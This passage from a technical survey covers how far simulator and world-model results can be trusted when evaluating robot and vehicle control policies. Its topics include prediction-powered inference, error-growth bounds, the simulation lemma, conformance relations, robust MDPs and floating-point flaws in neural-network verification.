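On this line, the error is largest for the worst policies. A policy that never succeeds appears to succeed 8.7% of the time, while one that nearly always succeeds gets about the right score. Training on examples of what different actions would have led to reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *ProWorld* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding failed attempts to the training data.

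World models are also poor at predicting where a policy stops being reliable. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, mostly against physics simulators. It used 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate changed sharply, for instance because an object had moved a few centimetres. The world models understated the change in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

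A world model can also predict how often policies succeed better than it predicts how they fail. The world model that best tracked differences in success between policies had a correlation of 0.60 for success, but only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in the physics simulator itself, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.90, so chance variation does not explain the difference. In a block-sorting task, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of runs. In one world model, the figure was 6% and most failures happened later, when the robot put a block down, so an engineer relying on that model would have tried to fix the wrong step.

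### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

If a simulator has a consistent error, a few physical trials can reveal and correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called *prediction-powered inference*. They run a small number $n$ of test cases both on the robot and in the simulator, and many more cases, $N$, in the simulator only. In its simplest form, the estimate of the policy's real average score is

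$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - f_j\right),$$

where $f$ is a simulated score and $Y$ is a real one. The first term is the simulator's answer, and the second is its average error in the paired cases. If the simulator gives 0.80 over 1,000 cases, but in 60 paired cases it averages 0.78 and the robot only 0.70, the estimate is 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that all the cases come from the same distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same method for delicate handling tasks.

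A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise. With unlimited simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes from the differences $Y - f$ between real and simulated scores in the paired cases. The simulator helps only if these differences vary less than the real scores do. If simulated and real scores have the same variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the differences is $2(1-\rho)$ times that of the real scores, so $\rho$ must be above 0.5 for the simulator to help.

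The experiments fit this rule. Badithela and colleagues tested two policies that pick up toy food and other objects with a robot arm, using 60 paired cases each time.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General policy, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General policy, three positions | −0.05 | none |

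The last two rows use the same policy, robot and simulator, and differ only in whether the tests include a fourth starting position, which was hard both in the simulator and on the robot. Nearly all the correlation came from that position. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would fail. A high correlation across a mix of easy and hard cases, or of good and bad policies, may therefore be little evidence that a simulator can predict the remaining failures of an already good policy.

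Other methods relax the practical requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from simulated data or data from earlier versions of a policy, so the extra data need not match the physical trials case by case. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, use simulators to tighten bounds that remain valid no matter when the engineer stops testing. With an ordinary confidence interval, an engineer who checks after each trial and stops once the result looks good will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies.

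These methods estimate averages, and rare failures remain difficult to estimate. Suppose a policy is safe in all 60 paired cases, both in the simulator and on the robot. The false-safe rate could still be as high as 4.9% at 95% confidence. A million more simulated runs would not lower that figure, because they don't show where the simulator and the robot disagree. To get below 1%, an engineer needs 299 simulator-safe cases that are also all safe on the robot. The statistical bound inside a simulator requires the same number of runs, but here every run has to be physical.

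Zhao and colleagues describe a related problem in checking whether a simulator is good enough. They propose accepting a simulator if its failure rate is, with high confidence, close to the real one. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The test requires 95% confidence that the true rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. The observed rates are that close, but the simulator fails because the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%, and only an improved simulator passes.

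The check is much weaker when failures are rare. If a car fails in one scenario out of 1,000, it has a 61% chance of completing 500 real scenarios without failing. If it does, a simulator in which the car can never fail would match the real results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues therefore want engineers to combine such comparisons with other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models. They also note that two equal failure rates can come from different failures, as they did in the two-by-two table above.

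### What regulators ask of a simulator

European law already allows simulation as evidence for the approval of fully automated vehicles. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to show that its simulation tools are credible, and it lists five properties to assess:

- *Capability:* what the tools can model, and what risks come with using them.
- *Accuracy:* how well they reproduce measured data.
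- *Correctness:* whether their data and algorithms are sound.
- *Usability:* what training and experience the users need.
- *Fitness for purpose:* whether the tools suit this driving system and the conditions in which it will operate.

The manufacturer must compare simulated results with physical tests and define the indicators that measure how well they agree. The rules do not set a maximum false-safe rate, though a manufacturer could choose one as an indicator.

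The regulation also calls for the manufacturer to estimate the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs, parameters and structure, and to work out how this uncertainty affects the results. The larger the uncertainty, the larger the safety margin the manufacturer must add when it relies on simulated tests. For the car that stops 1.75 m short of an obstacle in the simulator, a pass would count only if the uncertainty in the stopping distance were less than 1.75 m.

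## How a small error per step grows over a run

To decide how large a safety margin must be, an engineer needs to know how far a real run can stray from the simulated one. A simulator's error is easiest to describe for a single step. But in a run, each step starts where the last one ended, so early errors carry over into later steps, where they may fade, add up or multiply.

### Systems without randomness

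When the policy chooses the input, state $x$ is followed by $F(x)$ in the real system and by $\hat F(x)$ in the simulator. Let $d$ be the largest error the simulator makes in one step, and let $L$ be the largest factor by which one simulated step can multiply the distance between two states, called the *Lipschitz constant* of $\hat F$.

$$|F(x)-\hat F(x)| \le d, \qquad |\hat F(x)-\hat F(y)| \le L\,|x-y|$$

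Start both systems in the same state, and let $\delta_k$ be the distance between them after $k$ steps. Then

$$\delta_{k+1} = |F(x_k)-\hat F(\hat x_k)| \le |F(x_k)-\hat F(x_k)| + |\hat F(x_k)-\hat F(\hat x_k)| \le d + L\,\delta_k.$$

Each step multiplies the old deviation by at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $d$. After $K$ steps, this gives

$$\delta_K \le d\,(1+L+\dots+L^{K-1}) = d\,\frac{L^K-1}{L-1},$$

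or $Kd$ when $L = 1$. Suppose the simulator errs by up to 1 cm per step and the run lasts 50 steps:

| $L$ | Largest deviation after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.6 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m |
| 0.9 | just under 10 cm |

With $L = 0.9$, the deviation stays below $d/(1-L) = 10$ cm however long the run lasts.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers random systems, for actions fixed in advance. They showed that $L$ can be the smaller of the simulator's constant and the real system's, so an engineer can use the simulator's constant without knowing the real one. They also showed that the bound is exact for linear systems without randomness.

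### When feedback helps and when it hurts

For example, a robot meant to drive in a straight line might drift sideways by up to 1 cm per step, which the simulator leaves out. If the robot never corrects its course, $L$ is 1 and it may be 50 cm off after 50 steps. If it steers back by a tenth of its current offset at each step, $L$ is 0.9 and it stays within 10 cm. The feedback corrects most of the accumulated drift, even though the policy has no information about the simulator's error.

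A proof gets this benefit only if $L$ is computed for the policy and the system together. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) instead uses separate constants, $L_f$ for the system and $L_\pi$ for the policy, and combines them as $L_f(1+L_\pi)$. For the robot that steers back by a tenth, this gives $1 \times (1+0.1) = 1.1$, so the bound is 11.6 m instead of 10 cm. The formula is valid, but it gives the same result whether the robot steers towards the line or away from it.

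Feedback can also make errors grow. Åström (2019), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists among its benefits that it makes good systems from bad components, and among its drawbacks that it may cause instability. A common cause is delay. Suppose the robot is knocked 1 cm off the line, with no other errors, and steers back by its full measured offset at each step. With a current measurement, it is back on the line after one step. If the measurement is always two steps old, its offsets in centimetres are

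1, 1, 1, 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 3, 0, −4, −7, …

The robot keeps steering after it reaches the line because it is still reacting to old offsets. Its swings grow by about 15% per step, and after 50 steps it is 11 m from the line.

Testing the simulator on a robot that is already on the line would not reveal the missing delay, since the real and simulated robots would both stay there. The JuliaControl software tutorial *When are two systems similar?* works through a related example from a textbook by Åström and Murray. Two models differ only in that one has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds. Given the same constant input, they respond so similarly that they would be hard to tell apart from noisy measurements. But when a controller feeds the output back, the model without the lags settles and the other becomes unstable. The controller makes the model without the lags respond within about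 0.01 seconds, which is faster than the lags allow.

The reverse can happen too. A third model in the tutorial is unstable without feedback, yet with feedback it behaves almost exactly like the first. Control engineers therefore use a distance called the *ν-gap*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar two models are under feedback. It is 0.89 for the pair that looked alike and 0.02 for the pair that looked different. If a controller stabilises a model with a margin $m$, it also stabilises every system within a ν-gap of $m$. This guarantees only that deviations eventually die out, so the system can still cross a safety limit before it settles.

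A more cautious policy can also help. JuliaControl notes that cutting the feedback strength to a fifth stabilizes the model with the lags.

### Random systems

When the next state is partly random, the simulator and the real system each have a distribution over next states. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one event. Suppose that when the policy chooses the input, the distance between the simulator's distribution and the real system's is at most $e$ at every state.

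We can bound the error over a run by imagining both systems running side by side with linked random draws, a technique called *coupling*. If we plot their next-state distributions as histograms on the same axes, the area they share is at least $1-e$, so a single random draw can send both systems to the same next state with probability at least $1-e$. Otherwise, each system's next state comes from the part of its histogram that the other lacks, and the systems move to different states. Each system on its own still follows its correct distribution.

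Both systems start in the same state, so they are still together after $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. As long as they are together, a crash happens in both or in neither. The probability of a crash, or of any other event $A$ during the run, can therefore differ by at most the probability that they have separated:

$$|P(A)-\hat P(A)| \le 1-(1-e)^H \le He.$$

For a run of 1,000 steps, the bound is:

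| $e$ | Largest difference in any probability |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% |
| 0.000000001 | one in a million |

With $e = 0.001$, a policy that never crashes in the simulator could crash in 63% of real runs, so the bound is nearly useless. To show that such a policy crashes in at most one real run in a million, $e$ must be about one in a billion. Checking by observation that a single kind of fault is that rare would take about three billion steps without it.

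*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the same bound and shows that no smaller one holds in general. In its example, one system never reaches a certain state, while the other has a chance $e$ of reaching it at each step. If that state is a crash, the first system is like a simulator that leaves out a rare fault.

Total variation distance also limits how well an observer can tell two systems apart. Suppose the observer sees a run and must guess which of two equally likely systems produced it. With a per-step error of $e = 0.001$, the observer is right at most 50.05% of the time after one step, but up to 82% after 1,000 steps.

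When a simulator merges similar states into groups, the definition of "close" needs care. Bian and Abate describe a row of states in which each state has almost the same chance of failure as its neighbour, but the first never fails and the last always does. One published definition of approximate similarity treats the whole row as one group. Under that definition, a simulator counts as approximately similar to the real system even if it goes to the first state when the real system goes to the last, which makes their probabilities of failure differ by 1 after two steps.

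The bound can be tighter if the simulator is accurate in most of the states the policy visits. At each step, the two systems separate with a probability that depends only on the error in their current state. The total probability of separation is therefore at most the sum of the errors along the run, averaged over runs. If the simulator is completely wrong in one state, but the policy enters that state only once in 1,000 runs, the state adds at most 0.001 to the bound.

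*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) uses an average of this kind over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. *Memphis* (2026), which describes a simulated test for AI agents, averages over real runs. Its bound gives no numerical guarantee because the paper does not estimate the errors of single steps. Each such average applies to only one policy, and training may produce another policy that enters the bad state in every run.

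The program that checks whether a run was safe can also make errors. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that when this program scores only the final state, its average error adds to the bound once, however long the run is.

### The simulation lemma

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually judge a policy by its total reward, not by the probability of one event. They often multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count less. These weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, called the *effective horizon*, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

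In 2002 Kearns and Singh published the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the error in this total. Let $V$ be the policy's expected total in the real system and $\hat V$ its expected total in the simulator. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's rewards are wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$ per step, then

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Many papers use $\epsilon_T = 2e$ instead of $e$, which puts an extra 2 in the second denominator.

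A wrong reward affects only its own step, so the first term contains the effective horizon once. The second term contains it squared because a wrong transition can affect the rest of the run. This can happen at about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and each time it can reduce the total later reward by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

For long horizons, the lemma overestimates the damage. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof allows the simulator to misplace a fresh share $e$ of the probability at every step. Eventually the misplaced shares add up to more than the total probability. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, as in the coupling proof, and get

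$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

The table compares the two bounds for $e = 0.001$ and correct rewards, as a share of the largest possible total.

| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 1,000% | 90.9% |

The error can't exceed 100%, so the original bound gives no information in the last row. The new bound never exceeds 100%, and it is the best possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two systems for which the error equals the bound. One stays forever in a state that gives 1 point per step. The other earns slightly less in that state and has a chance $e$ at each step of moving to a state that gives nothing.

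The improvement matters little for strict safety claims. These require a very small $e$, and for small errors the two bounds nearly agree.

For a single event such as a crash, the squared dependence disappears. If the total is a discounted probability of crashing, a wrong transition can change it by at most 1, and the percentages in the last column also bound its error. But discounting can give late crashes very little weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 1,000 counts for 0.004% of a crash at the start. For a mission of known length, the bound $1-(1-e)^H$ is therefore better.

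*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that some training methods run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time because of the squared growth. It also describes a version of the lemma in which the model error is multiplied by the effective horizon only once. This version measures the error by comparing how often each transition occurs over whole runs in the simulator and in reality, rather than step by step. Making this error small requires more data. A second term, for how much the policy differs from the one that collected the data, still grows with the square of the effective horizon.

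### A millimetre's difference with a total variation distance of 1

Suppose a simulator without randomness places a robot at 5.000 m and the real robot stops at 5.001 m. The event "the robot is at exactly 5.000 m" has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 in reality, so the total variation distance is 1, as it would be if the real robot were a kilometre away. The coupling bound is therefore useless after a single step, even though the deviation bound with $L = 1$ limits the position error to 5 cm after 50 such steps.

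Asadi and colleagues therefore use the *Wasserstein distance*. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. For the two robot positions, it is 1 mm. Dann and colleagues also recommend distances that account for geometry when states are continuous.

But an average distance can hide a rare disaster. The table compares two errors that a simulator might make in a single step.

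| What the simulator leaves out | Total variation | Wasserstein | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift of 1 mm at every step | 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm |
| A 1 m jump in one step out of 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 mm | 1 m |

Both errors have the same Wasserstein distance, but near a wall only the second is likely to matter. Total variation distance suits rare, large errors, and the largest deviation suits small errors that are always present.

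A Wasserstein distance can still support a safety claim if the policy keeps a margin. If the Wasserstein distance at some step is $W$ and the simulated robot always stays at least $m$ from the wall, the real robot reaches the wall at that step with probability at most $W/m$, because otherwise the average deviation would exceed $W$. With $W = 5$ cm and $m = 1$ m, the probability is at most 5%. Adding up these probabilities over all steps gives a bound for the whole run.

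### Branches and collisions

The deviation bound assumes that nearby states lead to nearby states, which fails where the system branches. If two robots approach a post almost head-on, 1 mm apart, one may pass on the left and the other on the right. No reasonable value of $L$ covers this, because the distance can grow from a millimetre to metres. Digital machines branch all the time. For example, a tiny timing error can produce a lag frame, so that the game discards a different input than it otherwise would.

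Contact can enlarge a deviation even when the real and simulated runs take the same branch. Suppose a part moves towards a conveyor belt that carries parts away at 1 m/s, and the simulator places the part 1 mm too close to the belt. If the part approaches at 1 m/s, it reaches the belt a millisecond later than predicted and ends up 1 mm behind its simulated position. If it approaches at 1 cm/s, it arrives a tenth of a second late and ends up 10 cm behind.

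Robotics researchers use a *saltation matrix* to calculate the deviation between two runs just after an impact or switch from the deviation just before it. In the formula in *Hybrid Event Shaping to Stabilize Periodic Hybrid Orbits* (2021), the speed of approach to the contact appears in a denominator, so the deviation grows without limit as that speed approaches zero and the contact becomes a graze. *Saltation Matrices* (2023) derives the matrix for a broad class of systems with impacts or switches. The method is an approximation for small deviations and does not cover cases where one run makes contact and the other misses.

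The deviation bound remains usable if the run stays away from branches. If the simulated robot passes at least 20 cm to the left of the post and the deviation is at most 10 cm, the real robot also passes on the left. The coupling bound needs no such condition, because its proof does not assume that nearby states behave alike.

### Loose bounds and real dangers

A small bound on the error is evidence of safety, but a large one doesn't show danger, because the actual error can be far below it. Timor and colleagues compared their bound on the error in total reward with the actual error in 525 simulated cases. The bound always held, but in the median case it was about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases the actual error was more than 99.9% of the bound, so it would be unsafe to divide all such bounds by 65.

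Bian and Abate used a simplified weather model to calculate the probability of two consecutive rainy days within three days. Their method guaranteed that the answer would be within a few thousandths of the true value, and the actual error was 0.0004.

The coupling bound can be loose because it treats any separation between the simulated and real runs as complete and permanent. Suppose a robot's position changes at each step by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the simulator leaves out a steady drift of 1 mm per step. The total variation distance for one step is about 0.04, so the bound for 50 steps is 87%. The exact distance over 50 steps is 28%, because the random movements partly hide the drift.

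The same error per step can also be fatal or harmless, depending on what the simulator gets wrong. With $e = 0.001$, the simulator might leave out a brake failure that happens once in 1,000 steps, or a bird that flies past equally often. The bound is 63% in both cases. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static reproduces real runs poorly but can still give every policy the right score. To tell whether a large bound reflects a real danger, an engineer has to ask which errors could bring the system closer to a forbidden state.

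Some large deviations are real, however. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves a lower bound on the expected deviation that grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a limit. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured such growth in simulated control tasks. They used the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which a tiny deviation grows over a long run. The exponent is positive when deviations grow exponentially and negative when they fade.

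In simple tasks such as balancing a pole, deviations faded under policies trained with two of the three methods tested. In standing, walking and running tasks, deviations grew exponentially under policies from all three. When the robots took no action, the growth exponent was zero, so the policies caused the growth. In one walking task, changing the initial angle of the torso by 0.0005 degrees led to very different motion after about 50 steps.

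These deviations don't grow forever, because the robot stays within a limited range of movements. Two walking robots can be half a stride apart and both be upright. But total reward varied widely in Young and Pugeault's tests, so some deviations did affect performance. A guarantee for such a policy needs to depend on something other than the real run staying close to the simulated one, such as an invariant that the real system also preserves.

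## Proving safety for every system the simulator might stand for

An engineer can build a model that allows a range of behaviour, such as any braking strength between two limits, and prove that the policy is safe for every behaviour in that range. Such a proof does not require the real run to stay close to any one simulated run.

### Why safety carries over from a model that allows more

A *trace* is the sequence of outputs that a system produces in one run. A model over-approximates the real system if every trace of the real system is also a trace of the model given the same inputs. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018) call this relation *trace conformance* in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*.

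Suppose that every trace of the real system is also a trace of the model. If no trace of the model contains a collision, then no trace of the real system does either, so the real system is also safe. This holds even if the model allows behavior that never occurs in the real system.

Comparing whole traces is rarely practical, so engineers look for a *simulation relation*, which involves only single steps. It pairs states of the real system with states of the model so that:

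- each starting state of the real system has a partner among the model's starting states;
- partners produce the same output;
- whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model can move from the first state's partner to a partner of the second.

By induction, the model can follow the real system through any run. For example, if a real car briefly brakes at 7 m/s², a model that allows any braking from 5.5 to 8 m/s² can do the same. If the same pairing also works in the other direction, it is a *bisimulation*, and neither system can do anything that the other can't.

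Over-approximation does not preserve every kind of statement. A guarantee that something good will eventually happen can fail because the real system stops. For example, a robot that freezes in a doorway has done nothing that is impossible in the model, so it is still safe, but it never arrives. Rausch and Oehlerking note that trace inclusion preserves such guarantees for systems that always have a next step. Claims about what is possible can also fail, since the robot in the model may reach the door only by a movement that the real robot can't make.

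Counterexamples don't always carry over to the real system either. If the car in the model crashes when its brakes decelerate it at 5.5 m/s², a real car whose brakes always achieve 8 m/s² may still be safe. A failed proof therefore doesn't settle whether the real system is safe. The engineer can look for evidence that the real system never does what the counterexample requires, narrow the model to exclude that behavior, and try the proof again.

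A model that allows everything over-approximates every system, but it is useless because no policy is safe in it.

### Comparing reachable sets instead of runs

Trace conformance is stricter than many safety proofs need. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys the alternatives. One of them, *reachset conformance*, compares only the states that each system can be in at a given time. For every time $t$ and every list of inputs $u$, it requires

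$$\text{Reach}_t(\text{real}, u) \subseteq \text{Reach}_t(\text{model}, u).$$

Suppose a modelled car stays in whichever lane it starts in, left or right, while the real car sometimes drifts across early in the run. At every moment, each car can be in either lane, so their reachable sets are the same. A proof that the modelled car never enters the ditch therefore also holds for the real car, but a proof that it never changes lanes does not, because changing lanes depends on the car's position at two moments of the same run.

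Errors in the simulator can also go unnoticed when the policy reacts to what it observes. For example, there may be an obstacle in the right lane and a policy that brakes only if the car starts on the right. The modelled car is safe, but the real one can start on the left, drift to the right and crash. The reachable sets of the model and the real car still agree for each fixed list of inputs, so the engineer must compare them with the policy running to notice the difference.

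*Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* (Roehm, Rausch and Althoff, 2022) states that verification results carry over from a model to a system only if the two conform. A computer can sometimes prove conformance between two sets of known equations. Rausch and Oehlerking explain that engineers have to rely on tests for a physical machine, and that one measured state outside the model's reachable set disproves conformance. Passing the tests raises confidence in conformance but does not prove it.

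### Enlarging the forbidden region

Requiring the outputs to match exactly is often too strict for machines that move through space, so Girard and Pappas developed *approximate simulation*, in which the outputs of paired states may differ by up to a distance $r$. With $r = 0$, this is an ordinary simulation relation. An *approximate bisimulation* is an approximate simulation in both directions.

For example, suppose a robot steers back by a tenth of its offset at each step, and the simulator leaves out a sideways drift of up to 1 cm per step. We can pair every real position with all simulated positions within 10 cm of it. If two paired positions are 10 cm apart, steering reduces the difference to 9 cm and the drift adds at most 1 cm, so they are still within 10 cm of each other after the step. Because this holds at every step, a real run and a simulated run that start within 10 cm of each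 other stay within 10 cm, however long they last.

For more complicated systems, Girard and Pappas look for a function of the two systems' states that is never smaller than the distance between their outputs and never increases as the systems run. If the function starts at $r$ or less, the outputs stay within $r$ of each other. Standard solvers can search for such functions, but a failed search produces no counterexample, so the engineer doesn't know whether the outputs drift apart.

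Once $r$ is known, we can show that the real robot is safe by enlarging the forbidden region by $r$ on every side and proving that the simulated robot stays out of the enlarged region. If the real robot were at a forbidden point, the simulated robot would be within $r$ of that point and therefore inside the enlarged region, which the proof rules out.

The enlargement can use up all the free space. A robot 40 cm wide in a corridor 60 cm wide has 10 cm to spare on each side. If $r$ is more than 10 cm, no simulated path passes the test, even if the real robot would get through every time.

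Differences in timing need a separate margin. If a simulated gate opens suddenly and the real one opens 0.2 seconds later, the two are in completely different states for those 0.2 seconds, so no small $r$ covers the difference. Some relations therefore allow events to shift in time as well as in space. If the simulated gate is open from second 1 to second 3 and events can shift by up to 0.2 seconds, the policy can rely on the gate being open only from 1.2 to 2.8 seconds.

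### Allowing an error at every step

A fixed distance $r$ must cover the worst deviation anywhere in the run. It is often less wasteful to add a bounded *disturbance* to each step of the model, so that the next state can be anything within $\gamma$ of the model's prediction:

$$\left|x_{k+1} - \hat{f}(x_k, u_k)\right| \le \gamma(x_k, u_k)$$

The bound $\gamma$ can be large where the model is poor and small elsewhere. The policy also observes the result of each disturbance and can correct for it before the next one.

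Sangeerth and colleagues applied this to the pendulum whose controller had failed in PyBullet. They estimated $\gamma$ from data and built a new controller that accounted for it. The new controller kept the pendulum in range, but from a smaller set of starting states. They repeated the experiment with a simulated wheeled robot, which hit an obstacle with the original controller and reached its target with the new one.

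However, the published error bound for the pendulum looks too large for a complete proof. It allows the angle to be wrong by about 0.005 radians per step, while a pendulum within its speed limit moves at most 0.0025 radians per step. If the error always pushed in the same direction, no controller could keep the pendulum in range. The experiment is good evidence that allowing for model error helps, but it doesn't establish safety for every error within the bound.

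Engineers can build the same allowance into a proof with a *barrier function*. This assigns each state $x$ a number $B(x)$, which is positive in every forbidden state and zero or less at the start. If no step can raise $B$ from zero or less to above zero, the system never reaches a forbidden state. Now suppose the simulator's next state is wrong by at most $w$, and $B$ changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Then it is enough to prove that

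$$B(\hat{F}(x)) \le -Kw \quad \text{whenever} \quad B(x) \le 0,$$

where $\hat{F}$ is the simulator's step with the policy in control. The error can use up the margin $Kw$, but it can't push $B$ above zero.

### Braking with any strength from 5.5 to 8 m/s²

The car that had to stop within 8 m was proven safe at 10 m/s only because the proof assumed that its brakes slow it at exactly 8 m/s². Suppose instead that the braking deceleration can be anywhere from 5.5 to 8 m/s² and can change during the stop.

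Let $v$ be the speed and $d$ the distance left, and take $v^2 \le 11d$ as the invariant. Each metre of braking reduces $v^2$ by at least $2 \times 5.5 = 11$ and $11d$ by exactly 11, so the invariant holds throughout the stop. With 8 m left, it requires $v^2 \le 88$, or a speed of at most about 9.4 m/s.

The original proof used the barrier function $B = v^2 - 16d$, which stays constant under full braking and so has no margin. The new function, $B = v^2 - 11d$, falls by 5 for each metre travelled under full braking, which is just enough to cover a 2.5 m/s² loss of braking.

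If the brakes may also respond up to 0.165 seconds late, the model must keep track of the delay that remains, $s$. The invariant becomes

$$\frac{v^2}{11} + vs \le d.$$

While the car waits for the brakes, $vs$ and $d$ shrink at the same rate, so waiting preserves the invariant too. The highest safe speed is now about 8.5 m/s.

| Braking strength | Delay | Highest safe speed at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
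| exactly 8 m/s² | none | 11.3 m/s |
| exactly 8 m/s² | up to 0.165 s | 10.1 m/s |
| 5.5 to 8 m/s² | none | 9.4 m/s |
| 5.5 to 8 m/s² | up to 0.165 s | 8.5 m/s |

Covering both uncertainties lowers the safe speed by a quarter, even for a car with good brakes. At 8.5 m/s, a car with full braking strength and no delay stops after 4.5 m and leaves 3.5 m unused. Better measurements can narrow the range of uncertainty and allow a somewhat higher speed. If the range is widened to include complete brake failure, the only safe speed is zero, so someone has to decide which failures the proof will leave out.

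Weak brakes are the worst case here, but strong brakes may be worse if another car is following closely. A proof has to cover the whole range of possible values, because in some systems the worst case lies between the extremes. For example, a machine may shake itself apart only when its motor runs at one particular speed, so testing only the slowest and fastest settings would miss the danger.

### Uncertain probabilities

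For rare events such as a wheel slipping, the uncertain quantity is often a probability. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model that specifies the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. An *interval MDP* replaces each probability with a range. A *robust MDP*, which is more general, has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions for each state $s$ and action $a$.

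To find a safe policy, the engineer imagines an opponent who always picks the worst distribution in the set. Let $p_k(s)$ be the lowest probability of a crash within $k$ steps that a policy can guarantee from state $s$. It is 1 in a crash state. In every other state $p_0(s) = 0$, and

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,p_k(s').$$

A computer can work this out one step at a time. If the real probabilities lie in the sets, the real crash probability is no higher than the result.

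Proving safety for every system the simulator might stand for can give a much tighter bound than adding up total variation distances, because the model can rule out impossible transitions. A car 100 m from an obstacle can't hit it in the next tenth of a second, whatever else the simulator gets wrong.

The calculation assumes *rectangularity*, meaning that the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for the others. In reality, one unknown often affects many states. Suppose a robot crashes only if its wheels slip at one corner and then grip at the next. The chance of slipping, $q$, is the same at both corners and is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The chance of a crash is then $q(1-q)$, which is at most 25%. A rectangular model lets the opponent choose 90% at the first corner and 10% at the second, which raises the chance of a crash to 81%.

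The 81% figure is a valid upper bound because the rectangular model allows everything the real floor can do and more. But it could lead an engineer to reject an acceptable policy. Without rectangularity, the step-by-step formula fails because the opponent's best choice at one corner depends on its choice at the other.

### The computer that runs the policy

A model that covers every road and every set of brakes can still omit the computer's rounding errors. Proofs about a neural network usually treat it as a mathematical function of real numbers. But computers use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. If a computer works from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 because $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, while $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$ gives 1.

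Researchers have studied the consequences mainly in image classifiers. A classifier is *robust* at an image if it gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of that image. A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove this.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for images where the proof was wrong. They trained networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs and verified them with MIPVerify. They dimmed each test image until the verifier could only just certify it, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and then made random changes of about one part in five million to that image.

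Researchers tested five implementations of the same network arithmetic on 32 images from each of two datasets, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. This happened at least once with every implementation, and in 32 of 64 cases with one that saves time by rearranging the calculation.

Jia and Rinard deliberately searched at the edge of what the verifier would certify, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary use. A more cautious verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed versions. It over-approximates the network's outputs, which left a large enough margin to cover the rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a false certification with a network they had built for the purpose. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported errors within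 the certified distance of unaltered test images.

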